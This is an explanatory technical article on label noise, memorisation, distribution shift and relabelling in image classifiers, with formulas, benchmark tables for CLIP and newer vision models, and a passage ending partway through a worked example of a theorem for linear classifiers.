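# Label noise, distribution shift and model-assisted relabelling in image classification

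## Label noise, distribution shift and relabelling: the basic ideas

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of images that people or software have already labelled. Training sets commonly contain some wrong labels. This is called label noise, and the share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate. The images a classifier is used on may also differ from its training images, which is called distribution shift. For example, a network trained on daytime photographs may be given pictures taken at night. Either problem can lower accuracy, and researchers have tried to correct both by relabelling, in which a model assigns a new label to replace a given label or a classifier's own prediction.

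### How a wrong label misleads training

For each image, the network computes one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine the scores, so as to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For $n$ images and $C$ classes, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write it as

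$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c^{[i]} \log p_c^{[i]}$$

where $p_c^{[i]}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for image $i$, and $y_c^{[i]}$ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other. Only one term of the inner sum survives, so the loss on an image is minus the logarithm of the probability on its recorded label. The true class appears nowhere in the formula.

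Suppose the network receives a photograph of a cat and outputs 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The slope of the loss with respect to the three scores is $p - y$, and each training step moves the scores in the opposite direction. If the recorded label is "cat", then $p - y$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so the step raises the cat score and lowers the other two. If an annotator clicked "dog" by mistake, $p - y$ becomes (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the step lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, weakening the weights that produced the correct prediction.

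A wrong label also pushes the network harder than a correct one, and the gap widens as the network improves. Once the network gives the cat class a probability of 0.95, the gradient of the loss with respect to the cat score has size 0.05 for a correct label and 0.95, in the opposite direction, for a wrong one.

### Kinds of label noise

Researchers sort label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. With uniform noise, every image is equally likely to be mislabelled, and every wrong class is equally likely to replace the correct one. If the noise rate is $\epsilon$ and there are $K$ classes, each wrong class has probability $\epsilon/(K-1)$. For example, an annotator who labels some of the images at random produces uniform noise, so a truck is labelled "frog" as often as "automobile".

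In class-conditional noise, the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Annotators mistake trucks for automobiles much more often than for frogs, but every truck has the same chance of each mistake. A transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that one class is recorded as another, describes this noise completely. The confusion can go in only one direction. In an invented example from Gala's lecture *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, annotators label 40% of docks as rocks but never mislabel a rock.

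With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label also depends on the individual image. A truck in a blurred front view is more likely to be mislabelled "automobile" than one in a sharp side view. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) give blurred images as a typical case in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*.

Much of the research uses artificial noise of the first two sorts because it is easy to make by flipping some labels in a clean dataset. To study the errors people make, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdsourcing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, with three workers labelling each image. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, offers several sets of labels, whose noise rates depend on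 how the three answers are used to choose a label. The last column below gives the accuracy of an ordinary network (a 34-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy) on the unchanged test images.

| Labels used for training | Noise rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 labels | treated as 0% | 92.9% |
| Majority vote of the three workers | 9.03% | 87.8% |
| One worker's answer (three versions) | 17.23% to 18.12% | 85.0% to 86.5% |
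| A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.21% | 77.7% |

With two labels in five wrong, the network loses about 15 percentage points of accuracy, much less than the noise rate. Voting helps a good deal but cannot catch every error. The three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all right on only 59.79%, so they all chose the same wrong class on roughly 240 images.

Workers swapped truck and automobile about 25% to 30% of the time, far more than most other pairs. Wei and colleagues tested whether class alone explains the errors. They divided the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the rates of each mistake across the groups. Under class-conditional noise the rates should match, apart from chance, but they differed (p-value around $10^{-36}$). Human noise is therefore instance-dependent, which makes it harder to learn from. When Wei and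 colleagues replaced the noisiest human labels with artificial ones that had the same transition matrix, the ordinary network's accuracy rose by 9 points.

Some of these errors are debatable. In the companion dataset CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes and a noise rate of 40.20%, several pictures show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Counting their choice as noise rests on a convention about which object matters, and a relabelling model that chose "man" would be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

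The label errors in Clothing1M come from a different source. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, collected a million clothing pictures from shopping websites and automatically assigned each to one of 14 classes using keywords in the seller's description. When they checked a portion by hand, 61.54% of the labels were right. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, put the noise rate at 38.26% in the subset that has both a seller's label and a clean one. Sellers described hoodies as windbreakers or jackets, and knitwear is often confused with sweaters in the labels. The mislabelled hoodies tend to resemble each other, so here too the noise depends on the picture as well as the class.

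Models make labelling errors similar to those people make. Gu and colleagues trained networks on part of CIFAR-10, used their predictions as noisy labels for other images, and compared them with about 50 human labels per image. At each of three noise rates, the models' labels were closer to the human ones than random flips were, even flips with a matching transition matrix. The margin was small (a distance of 0.180 against 0.196 at the lowest rate). Still, a relabelling model's mistakes are likely to be concentrated in particular kinds of image, and a classifier trained on its labels can learn those mistakes as a pattern.

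### Memorisation and early stopping

A large network can fit even random labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with their usual settings. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give with ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Fitting wrong labels exactly, instead of learning the pattern that the correct ones share, is called memorisation. The result also undercuts the explanation that networks generalise because training can reach only simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that, if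 this were true, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels.

However, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) concluded in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the rest. They trained a small network 100 times from different random starts, each time for a single pass through the data. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others wrongly in nearly every run. On random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly.

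Liu and colleagues found the same order when they flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it switched to their recorded labels. The slope $p - y$ explains why. At first, all the examples push about equally hard, so the correctly labelled majority sets the direction. As the network fits that majority, the push from correct labels fades towards zero and the wrong labels dominate. Liu and colleagues proved that this also happens in a linear classifier, so it is not specific to deep networks.

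Early stopping exploits the delay by keeping the weights from the point in training when accuracy peaked on a set of labelled images held back for validation. With luck, the network has by then learned the shared pattern and few of the errors.

Early stopping may keep a network from learning rare or difficult images with correct labels, since these take longer to learn too. The validation labels may themselves be noisy, because producing a clean set takes human effort. The clear two-phase pattern comes largely from random flips. Wei and colleagues found that, at the same noise rate, networks memorise human errors more readily than artificial ones. Gala notes that fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, withstands label noise much better than training from scratch.

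### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Images from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). In its broadest definition, which *Position* (2026) takes from earlier work, distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of images and labels in training and testing, $p_{train}(x,y) \neq p_{test}(x,y)$. This definition covers two situations that call for opposite responses.

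*Temp-SCONE* (2025) illustrates out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation and OOD detection with a self-driving car whose classifier was trained on sunny scenes. If the camera records another car in fog, the classifier should still output "car", which is a known class. This is OOD generalisation, and the usual measure is accuracy on the shifted images. If a bear steps onto the road and "bear" is not one of the classes, no available label is right, so the system should perform OOD detection by flagging the image as unfamiliar.

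A classifier can be good at telling its known classes apart but bad at recognising images that belong to none of them, because training rewards only the first skill. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then found that its internal features could barely be used to detect pictures of dogs, if at all. Training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

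Researchers disagree about where the border between the tasks lies. Some hold that a classifier should cope with every shifted image of a known class, which leaves detection for new classes only. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some shifts ruin the image, and that it is then safest to flag the image and discard the prediction. Some benchmarks instead count shifted images of known classes as ID, as *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes. One paper may therefore treat the foggy car as OOD and another as ID, so a reported gain in "OOD performance" means little unless the reader knows whether the classes were known.

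### AUROC and F1

An OOD detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is. A simple method uses the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. The user then picks a threshold. One that flags few images can miss bears, while one that flags many can include ordinary cars. The ROC curve plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unfamiliar than a random ID image, so 100% is perfect and 50% is chance. In the experiment with dogs, Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 53.7%.

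F1 suits yes-or-no decisions at one fixed threshold, such as whether a label is wrong. It combines precision, the share of flagged labels that really are wrong, with recall, the share of wrong labels that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a detector flags 120 labels, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 67%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is about 73%. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because a detector that flags nothing would be 90% accurate.

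### Two operations called correction

The first operation repairs human labels in a training set. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, break it into steps: train a network on the noisy data, score how strongly its output disagrees with each recorded label, flag the labels with the highest scores, and relabel those. One good score is the network's highest output for any other class minus its output for the recorded class. In their tests, this score worked best in most settings when they computed it from the network's probabilities averaged over the whole of training, which includes predictions made before memorisation. To compare the flagging alone, they assumed that every flagged label then received the right class, but a real relabelling model may assign the wrong one.

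The second operation starts from new images that have no human labels. The classifier predicts a class for each image, a stronger model checks the predictions and replaces some of them, and the classifier then trains on the result. A prediction used as a training label is called a pseudo-label. Machine Vision Therapy, a 2024 method, works this way and uses a multimodal language model (a language model that also accepts images) to check the predictions.

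Relabelling a noisy dataset differs from labelling new images because the existing human labels are evidence, even when they are often wrong. Xiao and colleagues showed this in an experiment on Clothing1M. They began with a network trained on 47,570 clean labels, which had an accuracy of 72.63%. Further training on the other million images, with the network's own predictions in place of the sellers' labels, raised this to 73.04%. Using the sellers' labels as given produced 75.30%. A model that inferred the true class from both the image and the seller's label reached 78.24%. New unlabelled images have no seller's label, so their labels depend entirely on the classifier and its checker.

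Whether either operation makes a classifier more robust, meaning more accurate despite wrong training labels or shifted images, depends on the comparison. For repaired human labels, the baseline is the same network trained on the unrepaired labels, preferably with early stopping, since that simple remedy may achieve as much. For repaired predictions, comparison with the original classifier can overstate the benefit of repair, because fine-tuning on foggy pictures may help simply by exposing the classifier to fog. A fairer test fine-tunes a second copy on the same pictures with the uncorrected predictions, so that only the labels differ. The comparison should also include the checker's own accuracy on the test images, because if the checker beats the fine-tuned classifier, the main remaining reasons to fine-tune are cost and speed. All of these measurements need trustworthy test labels, since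 repairing a test set can raise or lower a classifier's measured accuracy without changing the classifier.

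## How classifiers fail when the images change

The effect of distribution shift is easiest to see in a finished classifier, whose weights stay the same while the test images change. Many studies use CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP can classify images from class names alone. One network turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, which is a long list of numbers. Another network turns a sentence $t_c$, such as "a photo of a corgi", into a vector $g(t_c)$ of the same length. Training gave matching images and texts similar vectors, so CLIP's prediction is the class whose sentence vector points most nearly in the direction of the image vector:

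$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_c)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_c)\|}$$

### One classifier on six test sets

In *Machine Vision Therapy*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, before any correction or fine-tuning. They used ImageNet and several sets of shifted images of known classes.

| Test set | Contents | Accuracy (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary photographs, 1,000 classes | 75.8% |
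| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs, 1,000 classes | 70.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings, 1,000 classes | 59.4% |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys and other renditions, 200 classes | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier models misclassified, 200 classes | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-V | Objects from unusual viewpoints | 51.8% |

Each score comes from a random sample of 5,000 images. Where Huang and colleagues also scored the full set, the two scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

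*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-V2 as a set of new photographs gathered by a procedure similar to the original ImageNet's. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50 drawings per class, collected through web searches. ImageNet-R (short for "renditions") includes paintings, origami and video game graphics, according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026).

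CLIP's highest score, on ImageNet-R, does not show that it recognises cartoons better than photographs, because ImageNet-R has fewer classes to choose from. *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) lists 200 classes each for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, a fifth of the full ImageNet list. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time with 200 classes and 0.1% with 1,000. A shorter list also removes many similar classes that CLIP might confuse. If the list contains a dozen kinds of terrier, CLIP can mistake a cartoon terrier for any of eleven others, but if it contains only one, the same image vector may be enough to pick the right class. A fair comparison would use ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

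ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover the same 1,000 classes as the validation set, so CLIP's lower scores on them, by 5.6 and 16.4 points respectively, reflect a loss of accuracy. The loss on V2 is surprising because its photographs look much like the originals. The new photographs may be somewhat harder to classify. The loss could also come from tuning the model to the validation images, but that is less likely for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet, because CLIP did not learn from ImageNet's labels.

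All these sets are shifted relative to ImageNet, but not necessarily relative to CLIP's training data, which comes from the web and probably includes many cartoons and paintings.

### Backgrounds and textures that accompany a class

A spurious cue is a feature that often appears with a class in the training images but is not part of the object. A classifier can learn such a cue even if every label is correct.

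Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of corgis and huskies, with 97% of the corgis photographed on a beach and 97% of the huskies in snow. Suppose also that the shape information the network can extract indicates the right breed 85% of the time, and that the two cues err independently. For a husky-shaped dog on a beach, the background multiplies the odds of "corgi" by 97/3, or about 32, and the shape divides them by 85/15, or about 5.7. The resulting odds are about 5.7 to 1 in favour of "corgi".

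A classifier that outputs exactly those odds has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss on these training images, so training pushes the network towards a rule that follows the background whenever the two cues conflict. That rule is 97% accurate on new images from the same source. Its accuracy falls to 50% if another photographer chooses the backgrounds at random, and to 3% if the pairing reverses, so that 97% of the corgis stand in snow. A network that used only shape would be right 85% of the time in all three cases.

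The Spawrious dataset follows this pattern. In its one-to-one version, each dog breed appears on one particular background with a set probability, and the probabilities differ between the training and test images. In the many-to-many version, groups of breeds are paired with groups of backgrounds, and the pairings change in the test images. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that CLIP ViT-L/14 was 92.5% to 96.7% accurate across six versions of the test, with 93.3% on the hard one-to-one version and 94.1% on the easy one. However, CLIP classified the images using the breed names and had not been trained on Spawrious, so it could not have learned the misleading pairings in the training images. A copy of CLIP fine-tuned on those images might do much worse.

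CLIP does have spurious cues of its own, which it picked up from the web. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, looked for them in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They first measured how strongly each pair of objects goes together:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of images that contain object $i$, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that contain both $i$ and $j$. The value is zero if the two objects appear together as often as chance predicts, positive for pairs such as toaster and microwave, and negative for pairs such as toaster and car. For each object, Gairola and colleagues then compared images that showed it with its most typical co-occurring objects against images that showed it with its least typical ones.

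A medium-sized CLIP model scored 9.5 points lower in mean average precision when objects appeared alongside things they are not usually seen with. This measure is higher when a model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. OpenCLIP, which trained on about two billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million, scored 11.0 points lower. More data from the same kind of source therefore did not reduce the reliance on surrounding objects, perhaps because objects such as toasters appear with the same things throughout the web. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the gaps did not disappear.

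Real photographs of unusual object combinations might be harder to classify for other reasons, such as clutter. To test this, Gairola and colleagues generated realistic scenes that combined objects never seen together in COCO's training images, and asked people to name what was in them. People named the main object 98.3% of the time when it appeared without the other objects and 97.3% of the time when it appeared with them. The accuracy of a classifier built on DINOv3, a 2025 vision model that learns from unlabelled images, fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. The main object was plainly visible, so its surroundings must have caused most of the drop.

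Gairola and colleagues largely fixed this failure by pasting objects beside unusual companions in the training images. The same type of classifier then reached 97.0% on the unusual scenes. The benefit was smaller on real photographs, where the gap between objects with typical and atypical companions shrank from 5.5 to 3.9 points. This may be partly because some of the added training scenes came from the same image generator as the unusual test scenes.

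Multimodal language models can also report absent objects that the scene suggests. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased an object from a photograph, left the objects that usually appear with it, and asked open models whether the erased object was there. They also ranked 18 models by how often each reported absent objects that the scene suggested. This ranking was almost unrelated to the models' ranking on questions about random objects (a rank correlation of −0.15). A model's ordinary error rate may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when the scene is misleading.

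Texture can act as a spurious cue, like background. Fur is a reliable sign of a cat in photographs, but a line drawing of a cat has none. A classifier that depends on fur will do poorly on the drawing even though the outline is clear. CLIP's loss of 16.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch fits this explanation but does not prove it, because drawings also lack colour, shading and often a background.

### Corruption and the loss of fine detail

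ImageNet-C measures how damage to an image affects a classifier's accuracy. It contains 75 altered versions of the ImageNet validation images, made by applying 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity each (*Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). The objects, backgrounds and labels stay the same, so the corruption alone explains any loss of accuracy. The table gives some of Huang and colleagues' 2024 results for CLIP ViT-L/14.

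| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 69.8% | 66.7% | 59.7% | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| Glass blur | 65.5% | 59.3% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 25.4% |
| Contrast | 70.6% | 69.3% | 64.8% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 69.2% | 50.6% | 64.1% | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| JPEG compression | 70.8% | 67.7% | 65.1% | 58.0% | 45.3% |
| Brightness | 74.3% | 74.0% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 68.1% |

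Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every pixel. If a network averages over $m$ pixels, these numbers partly cancel and the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$. The body of a dog may cover 10,000 pixels, so averaging can reduce the noise there a hundredfold. For a detail that covers four pixels, such as part of a whisker, averaging only halves it. Moderate noise therefore hides fine detail but leaves large shapes visible. Many ImageNet classes are dog breeds and other animals that differ in small features, so a classifier may still recognise a dog but choose the wrong breed.

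Blur removes fine detail by mixing neighbouring pixels. A change in brightness raises or lowers all the pixel values together and mostly preserves the differences between them, which is probably why it harms classifiers so little.

Noise reduces CLIP's accuracy more steeply at higher severity levels, by 3.1 points from level 1 to level 2 and by 16.3 points from level 4 to level 5. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, its accuracy falls from 68.9% at level 1 to 41.3% at level 5. But the levels are only a rough scale of difficulty. CLIP does worse on level 2 of the elastic distortion than on level 3, and a level-5 change in brightness reduces its accuracy less than level-3 noise does.

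Larger shifts also do more harm to multimodal language models. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested four versions of the open model LLaVA on 27 shifted variants of a set of questions about images. Some variants changed the pictures, some translated the questions into other languages, and some did both. GPT-4 judged the answers, which got worse as the shift increased. Changing both the pictures and the language did more harm than changing either alone.

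### Unfamiliar viewpoints

Photographers usually choose an angle that makes an object easy to recognise. A typical photograph of a bus shows its windows and wheels, but from directly above, the bus is a long rectangle with few of the features that CLIP learned to associate with the word "bus". Unlike noise, a new viewpoint can remove large features as well as small ones and introduce a shape that belongs to another class.

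ImageNet-V comes from *ViewFool*, a 2022 study by Dong and colleagues of "adversarial viewpoints", which are chosen because they mislead a classifier. CLIP ViT-L/14's 2024 score of 51.8% therefore reflects its accuracy on bad cases more than its accuracy from a random angle. EVA's ViT-g, a larger model of the same general type, scored 64.9% in the same experiments. That was a lead of 13 points, compared with only 3 points on the ordinary validation images (78.8% against 75.8%).

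ObjectNet uses real photographs to test how classifiers handle changes in viewpoint. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), it contains about 50,000 pictures of objects with varied camera angles, poses and backgrounds, and 113 of its 313 classes also occur in ImageNet. Because the background varies along with the angle, a low score does not show which of the two caused the errors.

Viewpoint also affects tasks other than naming objects. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), vision-language models judged how far a task had progressed by comparing an image with a visual demonstration. Most did substantially worse when the demonstration showed the task from a different camera position.

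### Images selected because models failed

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because standard ImageNet models misclassified them. Many show unusual viewpoints, backgrounds or appearances, so several of the causes already described can act at once. Choosing photographs that models misclassified also affects the measured accuracy.

When a test set contains only images that earlier models got wrong, a new model's score depends on how closely its mistakes resemble theirs, as well as on how good it is. For example, an old model and a new model might each be wrong on 25% of ordinary photographs. If a researcher keeps only the photographs that the old model got wrong, the old model's accuracy on them is zero. The new model's accuracy on them is 75%, the same as on ordinary photographs, if its errors are independent of the old model's, but zero if it makes exactly the same errors.

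A small accuracy gap between models on ordinary photographs can become a large one on ImageNet-A. In the 2024 tests, CLIP ViT-L/14 beat the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32 by 12.9 points on the validation images (75.8% against 62.9%) and by 37.1 points on ImageNet-A (69.3% against 32.2%). A large gain on ImageNet-A is good evidence that a model has overcome errors its predecessors shared, but weaker evidence of how it will handle difficult photographs in general, because nobody chose the images to expose the new model's own weaknesses.

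### How far newer models have closed the gaps

The best vision models of 2025 score well above CLIP on every one of these sets that has results for both. *DINOv3* (2025) compares its model with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder (PE-core), two successors to CLIP that also learn from images and text. Its tests use linear probing, which keeps the model frozen and trains only a new final layer, here on ImageNet's labelled training images.

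| Test set | CLIP ViT-L/14, class names only (2024) | SigLIP 2, linear probe (2025) | PE-core, linear probe (2025) | DINOv3, linear probe (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.8% | 89.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.2% | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.4% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.6% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 69.3% | 84.6% | 89.0% | 86.9% |
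| ObjectNet | – | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.0% |

The newer models make fewer errors than CLIP on shifted images, but their accuracy drops more between the validation images and ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP loses 5.6 points on V2 and 16.4 on Sketch, while the newer models lose 7.0 to 7.7 on V2 and 17.1 to 17.4 on Sketch. The drops are larger because accuracy has improved more on the validation images than on either shifted set. PE-core's error rate is 56% lower than CLIP's on the validation images, 38% lower on V2 and 31% lower on Sketch. The largest reduction, 64%, is on ImageNet-A, where the selection effect makes large gains easier.

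The comparison is uneven. The linear probes were trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which probably helps most on similar photographs and may keep the gap wide. The newer models also have advantages besides better training methods. DINOv3, for example, has about 7 billion weights, roughly 20 times as many as CLIP ViT-L/14.

A model that is robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another. SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are within a percentage point of each other on V2 and Sketch. On ImageNet-C, which *DINOv3* reports as an error score, DINOv3 does much better than SigLIP 2, at 19.6 against 30.0, with PE-core between them at 22.7. On ObjectNet, DINOv3 improved on its predecessor, DINOv2, by almost 13 points. Neither of these two models needed text or human labels before the final layer was added.

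Multimodal language models were less accurate at classification even before the images changed. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested several on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 625 classes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, was 76.4% accurate when given all 1,000 class names to choose from, while EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, reached 90.1%. Errors in the test labels explained part of the gap. With corrected labels, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and EVA-02 scored 90.0%.

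Much newer multimodal models still lose accuracy under shift, at least on visual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) gives October 2026 results on 24 tasks such as counting points, completing jigsaws and folding shapes. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.6% on the in-distribution puzzles to 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.3% to 48.7%. The models had no special training on either set, so some of the drop may be only because the out-of-distribution puzzles are harder.

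## Memorised label errors and accuracy on shifted images

The newer vision models that beat CLIP on ordinary photographs also beat it on drawings and other shifted images. More generally, classifiers with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy, which here means accuracy on shifted images of known classes. If this pattern always held, researchers could choose the more robust of two models without collecting shifted images. But wrong training labels can weaken the pattern and, under some conditions, reverse it.

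### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured the pattern using more than 3,000 trained models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of ID and OOD test sets, they plotted every model as a point, with its ID accuracy on one axis and its OOD accuracy on the other. On many of the pairs, the points fell close to a straight line once both axes were rescaled:

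$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between pairs of test sets.

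For 219 ImageNet models, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNet-V2. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it accounted for 98.4% of the variation on images from later years. Training a model for longer, on more images or with different settings moved it along the line. Models typically lost accuracy on the shifted images but kept roughly the same ranking.

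Tumour detection was one exception. On tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training images, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Still, the pattern has held on newer tests. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually altered images, larger models were more accurate on the altered images, and the analysis attributed this to their higher ID accuracy rather than to size itself.

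### What happens when networks fit noisy labels exactly

Miller and colleagues varied the models and the amount of training. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also varied the noise in the training labels.

Sanyal and colleagues first experimented on Colored MNIST, a set of artificially coloured handwritten digits in which a network has to tell digits below five from the rest. They flipped some of the labels at random and tied each digit's colour to its label with a probability of 0.35 in one group of training images, 0.7 in another, and only 0.1 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test images. They then trained small networks of various widths until each one fitted every training label, including the flipped ones. Networks with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy had higher OOD accuracy at low noise rates but lower OOD accuracy at high noise rates.

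The second experiment used FMoW-CS, a set of satellite images in which the region of the world is a spurious cue. Sanyal and colleagues simplified the task to five classes and paired each class with a region, for example military facilities with Asia. In the training set, 90% of the images followed the pairing. The OOD test images came from a later period and did not follow it.

Sanyal and colleagues also applied label noise with a probability of 0.5. The true class was still the most common label because there were five classes, and the wrong labels were divided among the other four. They fine-tuned about 400 networks pretrained on ImageNet, varying the architecture, width, learning rate and penalty on large weights.

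| Training condition on FMoW-CS | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added noise, all labels fitted | Positive |
| Noise of 0.5, all labels fitted | Negative |
| Noise of 0.5, not all labels fitted | Positive, but weaker than without noise |
| Noise of 0.5, region not tied to class | Almost none |

Because the relation is negative, a researcher who picked the network with the best ID accuracy would tend to pick one of the least accurate on the later images. This does not imply that noise improved any network.

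Exact fitting seems to matter, since the relation was positive among the networks that did not fit the training labels exactly. However, some of those networks had stopped training early, while others were narrower or had a stronger penalty on large weights, and any of these differences could have affected how they handled the shift. The last row shows that noise alone did not cause the reversal. Without the regional cue, ID accuracy was no longer a useful guide to OOD accuracy.

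Long training can realistically lead a network to fit its training labels exactly. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 came close to fitting all its labels at every noise rate tested.

### A theorem for linear classifiers

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an image by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, it predicts the positive class. A few features, such as the shape of a digit, indicate the class. The rest are nuisance features unrelated to the class, such as the exact pattern of specks in the background.

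If an image of the positive class has a negative label, the classifier cannot fit that label using the signal features, because they look the same as in correctly labelled positive images. It can only fit the label by putting weight on nuisance features that happen to set this image apart. Those weights then affect the score of every other image.

In the theorem, a distribution shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature, independently of the others, and leaves the signal features alone. If the classifier assigns an image to the positive class, the probability that the shift pushes its score to zero or below is at least

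$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\left(\tau\gamma - C/m\right)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $m$ is the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, meaning those with non-zero weights.
- $\tau$ and $M$ are lower and upper limits on the size of those weights.
- $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights. If $w_i$ is the weight on nuisance feature $i$ and $\nu_i$ is the average shift in that feature, then $-\sum_i w_i\nu_i / \sum_i |w_i|$ must be at least $\gamma$. If every feature moves by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, $\gamma$ is 1.
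- $\sigma$ limits how much the shift in each feature varies around its average. For a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation.
- $C$ is the highest score that the classifier gives to any image before the shift. The theorem requires $C \le \tau\gamma m$.

On average, the shift lowers the score by at least $\tau\gamma m$. Since no score starts above $C$, the average score after the shift is at least $\tau\gamma m - C$ below zero. The random part of the shift has a spread of at most $\sigma M\sqrt{m}$. $\Gamma$ is half the square of the ratio of $\tau\gamma m - C$ to $\sigma M\sqrt{m}$, so the bound approaches 1 as this ratio grows.

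For example, let $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = \sigma = 1$ and $C = 2$.

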